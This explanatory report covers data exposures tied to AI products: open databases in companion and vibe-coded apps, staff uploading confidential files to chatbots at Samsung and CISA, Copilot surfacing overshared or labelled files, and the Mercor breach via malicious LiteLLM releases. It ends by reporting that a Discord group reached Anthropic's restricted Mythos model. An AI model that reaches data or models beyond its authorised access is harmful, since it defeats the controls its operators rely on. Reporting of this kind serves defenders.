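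The app also needs a key to connect, and anyone can find that key in the app's code. Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a partner's security scanner, explains that the key is meant to be public and that safety depends on "row-level security", the company's name for rules about individual rows of a table. The key identifies the app but not the person using it.

If a companion app keeps everyone's messages in one table, the correct access rule lets each logged-in user read only their own rows.

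| Message in the table | Owner | Can Ana read it with the rule? | Can Ana read it without the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My test results came back" | Ana | Yes | Yes |
| "I haven't told my wife" | Ben | No | Yes |
| "My new address is…" | Chloe | No | Yes |

Without the rule, even someone without an account can read all three rows. But the app looks the same to Ana with or without the rule, because it requests only her messages. A developer who tests it by logging in and sending a few messages will find nothing wrong.

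An access rule can also be too weak. Chat & Ask AI, a popular chatbot app, used Firebase in a way that let anyone easily become an "authenticated" user and reach the stored data, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations*. In effect, the app checked whether someone had logged in but not whether the data belonged to them.

These mistakes are older than the current AI boom. A scan described in *18th March 2024* (Willison, 2024) found about 124 million unprotected records across 900 sites and apps using Firebase, including 20 million passwords, many in plain text.

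In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported 16,326 Supabase databases with tables that outsiders could read. UpGuard began with about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*). UpGuard mostly read the names of tables and columns, which suggested that more than half of the open databases held personal information.

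UpGuard checked a few databases more closely to confirm the data was real. One belonged to a service for creators of adult content and held records of 65,467 users, including identity document details, and more than 100,000 private messages. Another, linked to an African country's consular service, held the personal details and addresses of 25,000 people. UpGuard notified the owners whenever it confirmed a serious exposure.

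### Companion apps, a toy and face scans

An exposed conversation can do more harm when the user has treated the chatbot as a lover, a therapist or a friend. In the following cases, outsiders gained access to such conversations or to data about people's faces.

| Product | What outsiders could reach | People affected | How long | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai, 2024 | Email addresses and users' prompts | 1.9 million email addresses | Unknown | Reported extortion attempts |
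| Outabox, 2024 | Face data and scanned driving licences, according to an anonymous website | More than a million records claimed | Unknown | An arrest over alleged blackmail |
| Chattee and GiMe, 2025 | 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos | About 400,000 | Unknown | None known |
| Chat & Ask AI, 2026 | 300 million messages, by the finder's account | More than 25 million | Unknown, but closed within hours of the report | None known |
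| Bondu, 2026 | More than 50,000 children's chat logs | No figure | Unknown | None known |

Muah.ai let users design an "AI girlfriend" and chat with it without the usual limits on sexual content. In September 2024 a hacker stole users' email addresses and prompts, some of which described the sexual abuse of children. Many users had signed up with an address that contained their real name. Reports at the time said that someone had tried to blackmail IT workers who appeared in the data into giving access to their employers' systems.

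Cybernews found in August 2025 that the system relaying messages for Chattee and GiMe, two companion apps from the same Hong Kong developer, had no access controls. Anyone who located it could read what users and their AI companions were sending each other. The data contained few names but included IP addresses and device identifiers, which can help identify users.

Chat & Ask AI, which has had more than 50 million users, is a "wrapper", an app that gives people access to other companies' models. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that messages in the app's exposed database included requests for help with suicide. The database also held data from other apps by the same developer, Codeway.

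The researcher who found the problem, known only as Harry, reported it to Codeway on 20 January 2026. Codeway fixed it in all its apps within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Harry then tested 200 iPhone apps for the same flaw and found it in 103. We don't know how he chose them, so the proportion may not apply to iPhone apps in general.

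404 Media reported that Harry had also extracted about a million messages to analyse. This makes his account more convincing than if he had only looked at column names, but it also means that a stranger copied people's private messages. UpGuard's method was less intrusive, but it left UpGuard less certain about what most of the databases contained.

Bondu makes a toy that talks with children. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that anyone with a Gmail account could open a web portal containing children's chat logs and personal details. As with Chat & Ask AI, logging in gave people access to data they had no right to see. Bondu fixed the flaw after researchers found it.

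A child cannot judge what is safe to tell a toy, and parents, who can, may assume that the toy does not save conversations.

Outabox, an Australian company, supplied clubs with kiosks that recognised visitors' faces. In 2024 someone anonymously set up a website that they claimed held the company's records, where people could search for their own names. Police in New South Wales arrested a man over alleged blackmail. People can't replace their face as they can a driving licence. Stolen face data has limited use, however, because one company's numerical description of a face often doesn't work in another company's software. Ordinary photographs do work in other software, including the photographs on scanned licences.

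"None known" in the table refers only to public evidence. Victims of blackmail over sexual messages have good reason to keep quiet, and someone who receives a threat may not know which app the information came from. Still, researchers may have been the only people who accessed most of these databases.

*That AI you confide in may be an open book*, by the security company Oversecured, describes more such cases, in which companion apps exposed conversations and cloud keys. Oversecured did not name the apps because their developers had not fixed the flaws. This protects users from attackers, but it also keeps them from knowing which apps to stop using and prevents others from checking the findings.

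### Software written by AI

In "vibe coding", someone describes an app in ordinary language and an AI tool writes it. The tool may also create the database, so the app's owner may never have heard of access rules.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written any of its code. Days after the launch, Wiz found that Moltbook's Supabase database had no row-level rules, so outsiders could read and change the data. The data included 1.5 million access tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. With a token, a stranger could post as someone else's agent. Some private messages contained keys to other services. Moltbook's team closed the database within hours, with Wiz's help.

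Moltbook was one site, but Lovable, a Swedish company, lets customers make and publish apps of this kind in large numbers. The Hamburg security company Crissy Field studied them with the newspaper Handelsblatt, which published the findings in early November 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes how the researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined those that used Supabase:

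| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Lovable projects found | 159,041 |
| Projects that used Supabase | 34,545 |
| Projects that sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in | 24,664 |
| Projects with email addresses in those records | 7,403 |

Records sent to every visitor may be meant to be public. A restaurant's website, for example, may load its menu from a database. The email addresses do not prove there was a leak either, because some were public contact addresses or test data, as Crissy Field acknowledged.

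The headline figure of about 4,000 leaking apps is an estimate from a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. It marked an app as exposing sensitive information when it was at least 85% confident (Ganglani, 2026, *Lovable AI Data Leak*). Ganglani gives the share as 15.9% of all Lovable apps that used Supabase, but that would be nearly 5,500 apps. The percentage fits if it is a share of the 24,664 apps that sent records to visitors. About 4,000 apps would be roughly one in nine of those using Supabase.

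The researchers found more than 80,000 profiles from one forum, over 200,000 chat messages, 280,000 emails that a business had sent its customers, and more than 1,000 records with passport numbers (Ganglani describes passport scans). They didn't download whole databases, so the full amounts may be larger.

Common Crawl does not contain a representative sample of Lovable apps, and the study left out apps that used Lovable's own database feature, introduced in late 2025. Crissy Field also sells security checks, which gives it a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Handelsblatt reported that thieves could have exploited the weakness for at least a year, but this is not evidence that they did.

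Other studies have also found open databases, so the problem is unlikely to be an artefact of Crissy Field's method. In May 2026 the researcher Christopher Helm examined 670 German websites and found that almost half of the Supabase databases were open, according to KIberblick. His rate is much higher than Crissy Field's or UpGuard's, but the three looked at different sites and counted different things.

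Apps built with tools other than Lovable have also been exposed. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Israeli company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. On 10 November 2026, another security company, Claroc, reported 35,578 apps built with Grok that opened without a sign-in. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) says that many were harmless, but one contained a clinical briefing on an intensive care patient. An app like that may have no hidden flaw, as its maker may simply have published it without limiting who could open it.

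### Who is responsible?

Lovable told Handelsblatt that this was an industry-wide problem. Its documentation makes customers responsible for ensuring that an app is secure enough for its purpose. In 2025, a public register of software flaws listed weak access rules in Lovable's apps as a critical vulnerability. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) shows that Lovable disputed the entry on the same grounds, that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

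This has some merit, because the app's owner can know whether a table holds a menu or a list of patients, and Lovable cannot always tell. Lovable also runs a quick scan for missing rules and other problems whenever a customer publishes an app. Customers have to start the more thorough scan themselves. Lovable says that neither scan guarantees security. An app can pass a check for missing rules and still have a rule that gives everyone access.

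Amjad Masad, head of the rival company Replit, disagreed with Lovable's position. He argued in Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* that "we can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs" and that a tool that makes publishing easy should also make accidental exposure hard. Masad had a commercial interest in saying so, and Red Access later found exposed material made with Replit's tools too. But his argument is right, because Lovable sells to people who cannot program, and its AI sets up the parts of the app that they are least able to check.

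The platform should therefore be mostly responsible when an access rule is missing. It can block access to every new table until the customer decides who should see it, and explain that choice in plain language. Customers are still responsible for what they put in the app. Someone who collects passport numbers should have another person test the app first, even if it seems to work.

Another flaw, reported in April 2026, was in Lovable's own platform, so customers could not have prevented it even with perfect access rules. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) describes unauthorised access to chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable denied that this was a data breach.

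Supabase has some responsibility too, and it has changed its default settings. Tables that a developer creates by hand in its control panel now get row-level security automatically. Antipov points out that AI agents often create tables in other ways, which can bypass that protection. On 30 May 2026, Supabase also began to stop new projects from automatically making their tables available to apps. It planned to extend this to existing projects on 30 October, but existing tables would keep their old permissions.

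Someone therefore has to check each older app, and many owners will have lost interest or won't understand the warning. Only 24% of the site owners contacted after the 2024 Firebase scan fixed the problem, according to Willison.

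## Employees' uploads to chatbots and office assistants that surface confidential files

A company can lose control of a document when an employee pastes it into a chatbot, even if the company's databases are secure. Staff in Samsung's chip division did this three times in less than three weeks in March 2023. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot can also expose confidential files within a company by finding ones that too many employees could already open.

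### Three leaks at Samsung

Samsung Electronics had blocked ChatGPT at work for fear of leaks. On 11 March 2023 it let its chip division use the chatbot because managers thought staff needed to keep up with the technology. The company warned employees not to enter private information, but by 30 March it had identified three leaks, according to Jeong's *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (2023), published in the Korean magazine Economist Korea.

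One employee asked ChatGPT to fix a program that downloaded a database of equipment measurements, and pasted in all the faulty source code. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and tracking yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) and asked for improvements. A third transcribed a recording of a meeting with an app from the Korean company Naver, then gave the transcript to ChatGPT to write the minutes, so the meeting's contents went into two outside companies' products.

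All three employees were using ChatGPT for tasks it does well. It can't repair code it hasn't seen or summarise a meeting without a transcript, so they had to share the confidential material to get the help they wanted.

Samsung limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, roughly 170 words of English, and began investigating the employees. It told staff it might block ChatGPT altogether if the same thing happened again.

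On 1 May, Samsung announced a wider ban to staff in one of its largest divisions. Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Generative AI Use by Staff After ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) reports that the ban covered ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing on company computers, tablets, phones and internal networks. Employees could still use such tools on their own devices but could lose their jobs if they entered company information. Samsung said the ban was temporary while it looked for a safe way to use the technology.

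Channels TV (2023) identifies the division as mobile phones and appliances. Jeong reports that this division had not allowed ChatGPT in March either, and that the three leaks came from the chip division. The best-known corporate ban on ChatGPT therefore seems to have applied mainly to employees who were not involved in the leaks.

### What OpenAI could do with the code

Samsung warned its staff that anything they typed into ChatGPT went to an outside server and that the company could not get it back. It also feared that ChatGPT might show the material to other users.

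OpenAI received a copy of each ChatGPT prompt and could train its models on it, and it asked users not to share sensitive information, as Gordon (2023) reports in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. Users had to submit a form to opt out of training, according to Proskauer's *OpenAI eases procedure to opt out of inputs being used for training*. On 25 April 2023, after the three leaks at Samsung, OpenAI added a setting that turned off both chat history and training. It still kept those chats for 30 days to check for abuse, according to its post *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*.

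The second fear is harder to assess. Jeong wrote that the code had become training data, but OpenAI's terms show only that it could have. Even if OpenAI did train on the code, its models would not necessarily repeat it. Language models are most likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data, and each Samsung employee had pasted their code in once.

Strangers could also have seen the titles of the chats, even if no model was trained on them. On 20 March, nine days after Samsung's chip staff got access, a ChatGPT bug showed users the titles of other people's conversations.

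### Consumer and business accounts today

AI companies now offer different terms to businesses and consumers. The table lists the main rules for ChatGPT and for personal Claude accounts in late 2026.

| Account | Can the company train on chats? | How long it keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, depending on the user's settings | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | No | Up to 30 days |
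| ChatGPT Business | Not by default | Until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | The same, unless the employer sets a limit of 90 days or more |
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |

The ChatGPT rules come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Data governance and compliance* (2025), and those for deleted Claude chats come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* reports that Anthropic required existing personal users to choose by 28 September 2025 whether to allow training, and that the change did not apply to its business products. Google also promises business customers that it will not use their content to train generative models for others without permission.

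OpenAI and Anthropic may keep data longer for legal or security reasons. OpenAI had to explain this to customers when a court order in its dispute with The New York Times affected how long it kept chats. It said the order did not change whether it trained on those chats.

A business account addresses most of Samsung's concern about its data being used for training, but not its concern about data being stored on outside servers. The provider still has a copy that a thief can steal, as happened to Notion's customers through Fireworks.

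These terms also depend on which account an employee uses. Someone whose employer pays for ChatGPT Enterprise can still paste a contract into a personal account, where consumer terms apply. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read chats for specific purposes, including improving its models if a personal user has not opted out. Deleting a chat does not delete an uploaded file that ChatGPT has saved separately.

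### The acting head of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the US government's civilian networks. In the summer of 2025 its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Politico first reported the uploads on 27 January 2026, citing four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises Politico's report.

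The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", which restricts their release. The department blocked ChatGPT for most employees and offered its own chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps what users type inside federal networks. Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May.

According to the officials, security software detected the uploads in August and raised several alerts in the first week of the month alone. Senior staff then reviewed what Gottumukkala had uploaded and whether the uploads had done any damage, but their conclusions are not public.

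CISA said that he had short-term permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that he last used it in mid-July. That is hard to reconcile with alerts in August, unless the software flagged the uploads later. CISA's answer also doesn't make clear whether his permission to use ChatGPT included uploading restricted documents.

In a letter of 5 February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for the documents, the review's findings and the reason for the exception. He also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files, a step that could limit the damage.

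Later that month the department moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Nick Andersen Appointed Acting Director of CISA* notes that the move followed reports about the upload and about a failed polygraph test. The timing doesn't establish that either one led to the move.

### Measuring how often it happens

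The incidents at Samsung and CISA are poor evidence of how common such uploads are, because outsiders learned of them only through the press. In Samsung's April 2023 staff survey, 65% of respondents said generative AI tools posed a security risk. The survey measured concern rather than uploads, and some of the concerned employees may have pasted in documents themselves.

The study of chatbot conversations by Mollaeefar and colleagues covered only chats that people had chosen to share, which may be quite different from what employees paste in at work.

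Companies that sell software to block uploads can count them directly, since their products inspect what staff send to chatbots. But they see only their own customers' computers, they decide what counts as sensitive, and a high count helps them sell their software.

Reported leak rates also depend on whether prompts or employees are counted and on how sensitive data is defined, so they mean little without those details. Suppose 1,000 employees send 10,000 prompts in a month and the software flags 400 of them, all from the same 50 people. It would be accurate to report either that 4% of prompts contained sensitive data or that 5% of employees had leaked some. If the software also flagged every prompt with a customer's name, both figures might be several times higher with no change in employees' behavior.

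### Bans, blocks and approved tools

Employers have tried several ways to stop these uploads. Amazon was warning staff about confidential information by January 2023, and JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup had banned or restricted ChatGPT by the end of February. The evidence on what works comes mostly from individual cases like these:

| Measure | Where | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permission with a written warning | Samsung's chip division, March 2023 | Three leaks in less than 20 days |
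| Limit of 1,024 bytes per prompt | Samsung's chip division, after the leaks | Unknown |
| Ban on company devices and networks | Samsung, May 2023 | Unknown |
| Block with exceptions, plus automated alerts | CISA, 2025 | The acting director uploaded restricted documents under an exception, and the software noticed |
| Approved business accounts | Samsung, June 2026 | Too early to tell |

A written warning alone did not work at Samsung. The 1,024-byte prompt limit would have stopped someone from pasting in a whole program at once, but a password or a short formula fits within it, and an employee can paste a long file in pieces. The limit also does not protect files when staff connect AI tools to company accounts, because the tools then fetch the files themselves.

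A ban can keep chatbots off a company's network, but it cannot stop employees from retyping a paragraph into one on their phones. Samsung could only ask them not to. A ban also takes away a tool that saves employees time, which Samsung acknowledged by promising to build its own tools for translation, summaries and programming.

Blocking software checks outgoing text and files for listed items, such as card numbers or documents with a certain label. It can stop the upload or only report it. At CISA, the software produced alerts, but the documents still reached OpenAI. Exceptions are a particular weakness because the people senior enough to get one often handle the most sensitive documents.

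Samsung eventually changed its approach and let staff in its phone and appliance division use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 12 June 2026, according to Nam (2026), *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. The company kept its own system, Gauss, which connects to its internal software. Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* reports that Samsung ran a trial with 2,500 employees before the rollout.

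The chip division had no date at that point. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea would get ChatGPT Enterprise, which would include chip staff there.

Approved accounts are probably the best of these options, because they remove most of the reason to paste work into a personal account. Samsung's decision is only modest evidence for this, because the company also wanted to catch up on AI and supplies memory chips to OpenAI. CISA's director had an approved chatbot available and still wanted ChatGPT, which suggests that an approved tool has to be about as good as the one it replaces.

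### How Copilot finds a forgotten salary file

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, answers questions by searching the emails, chats and files that the employee has permission to open. Notion AI works in much the same way, and Gemini follows the same rule in Google's office programs. This approach relies on the permissions being set correctly.

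Many companies set file permissions incorrectly, usually by oversharing, which means that more employees can open a file than should be able to. Suppose a personnel manager saves a salary spreadsheet on the company's shared storage. Two colleagues need it by noon, so the manager shares it with "everyone" instead of looking up their names. All 3,000 employees can now read the file, though the others don't because they don't know it exists.

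Two years later, an engineer preparing for a pay review asks Copilot what senior engineers at the company earn. Copilot finds the spreadsheet, confirms that the engineer has permission to open it, and answers with the figures and possibly the names of the people who earn them. The engineer has not broken into anything and may not realise that the file was confidential.

An ordinary search for "salary" might have found the same spreadsheet at any time in those two years, but the engineer would have had to go looking for it, choose the right word and open the file. Copilot runs the search and reads the file when anyone asks an innocent question about pay.

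The company can fix this file in a minute by sharing it only with the two colleagues. Finding every other file with the same problem is much harder, since an old company may have millions of files, and many are meant to be open to everyone. One simple check is to give Copilot to an ordinary test account first and ask it about pay, redundancies and planned takeovers.

### The confidential email fault

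Companies can also label emails and files, for example as "confidential", and set data loss prevention (DLP) rules that block Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, this protection failed for some emails.

Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that Copilot's chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where the employer had a data loss prevention (DLP) rule. Microsoft told administrators that Copilot had "incorrectly processed" these messages. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, inboxes were unaffected. However, sent replies often quote the message they answer, so Copilot may have read some incoming mail as well.

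Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that the Copilot fault first appeared on 21 January and that Microsoft confirmed it on 18 February, by which time it had released a fix. But Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) gives 21 January as the date the fault was first identified, in which case it may have started earlier.

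Intelligibberish reports Microsoft as saying that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the emails in a person's Sent and Drafts folders are normally ones they wrote. Intelligibberish overstates the exposure when it says that Copilot showed protected content to "anyone who asked", since nothing in Microsoft's notice suggests that one employee could get summaries of another's mail.

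Even so, Microsoft's answer addresses only part of the labels' purpose. If a law firm had promised a client that no AI system would process certain letters, even a lawyer who had written one of them would have broken that promise by getting a summary of it from Copilot. The employer had done everything Microsoft asked and had no practical way to notice that the rule had stopped working.

The rules that block Copilot from processing labeled files also had a gap, because a label's protection could depend on where the file was stored. In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), a notice first published on 19 February, Microsoft said the rules would soon apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever customers stored them. The change was due to begin in mid-April. Microsoft attributed it to customer feedback and did not link it to the email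 fault.

### Private repositories that Copilot still knew

In February 2025 the Israeli security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot could return material from private GitHub repositories. The material came from the public web, not from an employer's own files, so this problem differed from oversharing.

Lasso's investigation, described in *Wayback Copilot* (2025), began with an August 2024 LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private repositories and exposing their contents. Lasso found that the repository in question had once been public, and that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved its pages then. GitHub now returned an error to anyone who tried to open the repository, but Copilot could still use the saved copies.

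Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at any time in 2024 and checked which ones their owners had since deleted or made private. TechCrunch reported that more than 20,000 of these, belonging to more than 16,000 organisations, still had data accessible through Copilot. Lasso named Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft among those affected. It had also named Amazon's cloud business, but Amazon denied being affected. Lasso removed the name on legal advice but stood by its research.

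These numbers are less alarming than they look. Every repository had once been public, so anyone could have copied it without Copilot, and many may have contained nothing secret. Lasso, which sells security for AI systems, promoted the finding as a new kind of attack (Lasso, 2025). But owners who had made a repository private to hide an exposed key, without revoking it, had good reason to worry.

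### The assistant or the permissions?

Copilot followed the salary file's permissions, which were wrong, so Microsoft can fairly say that its assistant gave nobody new access. A company that leaves a confidential file open to 3,000 people has a problem even if it doesn't use Copilot.

A confidential file shared with the whole company was safer before Copilot arrived, because people were unlikely to find it. Security specialists rightly distrust protection that depends on files being hard to find, but many companies relied on it without knowing, and Microsoft sells the product that removes it. Microsoft also designed the sharing menu that made "everyone" the easy choice. It could have Copilot ignore files shared with the whole company until someone reviews them, but Copilot would then also miss the holiday policy and the expenses form, which employees probably ask about more often than salaries.

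Microsoft was responsible for the email fault, since the customers' labels and rules were correct and Copilot failed to apply them. In the GitHub case, the owners had published the material themselves, but they could reasonably have expected Microsoft to stop serving it after they closed the repository, especially since Microsoft owns GitHub, Bing and Copilot.

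## The Mercor breach and other exposures at training-data vendors

AI developers also deliberately share confidential material with other companies. Training-data vendors, which hire people to write, label or rate the data used to train models, need the developers' instructions to do this work. In March 2026, hackers broke into one of these vendors, Mercor, which had worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The next month, outsiders used a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, reportedly finding it with the help of details from the breach.

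### What a vendor knows

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train and test AI models. Its chief executive, Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that its network has more than five million people.

A vendor has to pay its contractors and verify their qualifications, such as whether they are doctors, so it collects a lot of personal information. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm that is suing Mercor, lists video interviews, face data, identity documents, background checks, and tax and bank details. The lawsuit also alleges that a monitoring program called Insightful took screenshots of contractors' own devices. Such screenshots can capture anything open on the screen, including private messages.

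The vendor also knows what its clients are working on. For example, a lab that wants its model to get better at reviewing contracts might send the vendor tasks and a grading guide. The guide might award two points for noticing that a clause sets no limit on liability and deduct one for inventing a court case. A competitor who reads it learns which skill the lab is trying to improve, what its model probably gets wrong and which answers the lab rewards. This information could be more valuable than the finished data, because the competitor can apply the same method to its own models.

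Some of this material may also be stored with other companies. Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion as tools its projects can use, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs connect to more than 100 AI models through a single interface. Programmers download it nearly 95 million times a month from PyPI, the public registry for Python code.

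A hacking group called TeamPCP had earlier tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's automated release process used Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describes three mistakes that let the attackers get further. The process was not restricted to a known version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored there. As a result, Trivy could read the passwords, although it only needed to read code.

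The attackers used the stolen passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. These searched the computers they were installed on for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told anyone who had installed them to treat every secret on the machine as stolen. Customers who ran the company's official image were safe because it specified an exact version of each component.

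Sources disagree about the date of the upload. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March, but LiteLLM gives 24 March at 10:39 UTC. The confusion probably arose because the same group poisoned LiteLLM on 24 March and a different package, telnyx, on 27 March, according to Datadog Security Labs.

The malicious versions were almost certainly available for longer than the "about 40 minutes" that LiteLLM estimated and many news reports repeat. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, and PyPI is in a better position to know because it operates the registry. It received the first complaint after 79 minutes and took another 72 to block the files.

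People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The number of victims may be lower, since one company's systems may download the same library many times a day. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. PyPI now suggests that programmers wait a few days before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have been enough to avoid the malicious versions, although it can delay urgent security fixes unless programmers make an exception for them.

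### What Mercor confirmed and what the criminals claimed

On 31 March Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) calls Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge harm from the campaign. Mercor said it had acted quickly to contain the incident and hired outside investigators.

By then the extortion gang Lapsus$ was claiming to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor did not answer specific questions about this claim. Smalley also got no immediate answer, according to *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

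| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor had a breach linked to LiteLLM | Mercor | Confirmed |
| The intruders got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's virtual private network | Press reports cited by Hartman | Unconfirmed |
| They took 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of interviews and identity documents | Lapsus$ | The gang published samples, but the totals are unverified |
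| The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people | A contractor's lawsuit | Allegation |
| The thieves took clients' datasets and details of their AI projects | Reports circulating online | Unconfirmed |

Lapsus$ probably had at least some real data. The samples included what looked like Slack messages, records from an internal ticketing system, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. But Lapsus$ was auctioning the data, so it had reason to exaggerate what else it had.

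The four-terabyte figure also appears in court documents, which makes it look better supported than it is. Hausfeld says the breakdown in its complaint came from public reporting. The breakdown in that reporting came from Lapsus$. The Next Web writes that Mercor "found" a loss of about this size, but cites court filings and the hackers for the details.

The reported network credential would explain how a library available for less than three hours could lead to such a large theft. The malicious code would only have had to find one working login to the company's virtual private network, which lets employees reach internal systems from elsewhere. The intruders could then have taken their time copying files. It is also unclear how the login reached Lapsus$, though researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with the gang.

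### The labs' response

Wired reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. Meta did not comment publicly. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not stopped its projects with Mercor.

Less is known about the other clients. The summary of The Next Web's article lists Anthropic among the companies investigating, but the body says only that Anthropic had not commented on its exposure. Google was "understood to be assessing" the breach. None of these accounts shows that a competitor has seen a lab's training methods.

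Meta's decision to pause work with Mercor suggests doubts about Mercor's security, but it is weak evidence of what the thieves took. A pause keeps new instructions away from a vendor whose systems may still be insecure, but doesn't protect files the vendor already had.

### The contractors' lawsuits

Contractors sued Mercor almost at once. Lisa Gill filed a proposed class action in federal court in Northern California on 1 April, alleging that the company had failed to protect more than 40,000 people. HR Dive counted at least four such cases in that court in April. The OECD's AI-written summary, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, and The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the total at no fewer than seven by late April.

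Some plaintiffs are suing over Mercor's collection of the data as well as its loss. Hausfeld's case, filed on 21 April, alleges that Mercor used AI to score contractors and let clients review the results, creating profiles that the contractors could not properly see or correct. The case relies partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that covers background checks. Mercor has denied wrongdoing.

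Mercor's contract with its workers may keep many claims out of court. ClaimsHero, which is looking for claimants, says the contract requires arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge. ClaimsHero and its partner firms are therefore filing many individual claims. Arbitration is usually confidential, so the public might not learn much about what went wrong, even if a claim succeeds.

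### Mercor by late 2026

Mercor has kept growing since the breach. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor in July, when *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

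Mercor announced on 10 November that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the breach. Some of that money went to employees selling their shares, but the company has not said how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Foody's announcement does not mention the breach.

Customers and investors do not seem to have punished Mercor much for the breach. Demand for expert-made data was rising quickly, and a lab that left would have had to find the same specialists elsewhere. Mercor might have grown faster without the breach, though, and the lawsuits could still be expensive.

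### Outsiders in Anthropic's restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 50 organisations. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group on Discord, a chat service, had been using it since the day of the announcement.

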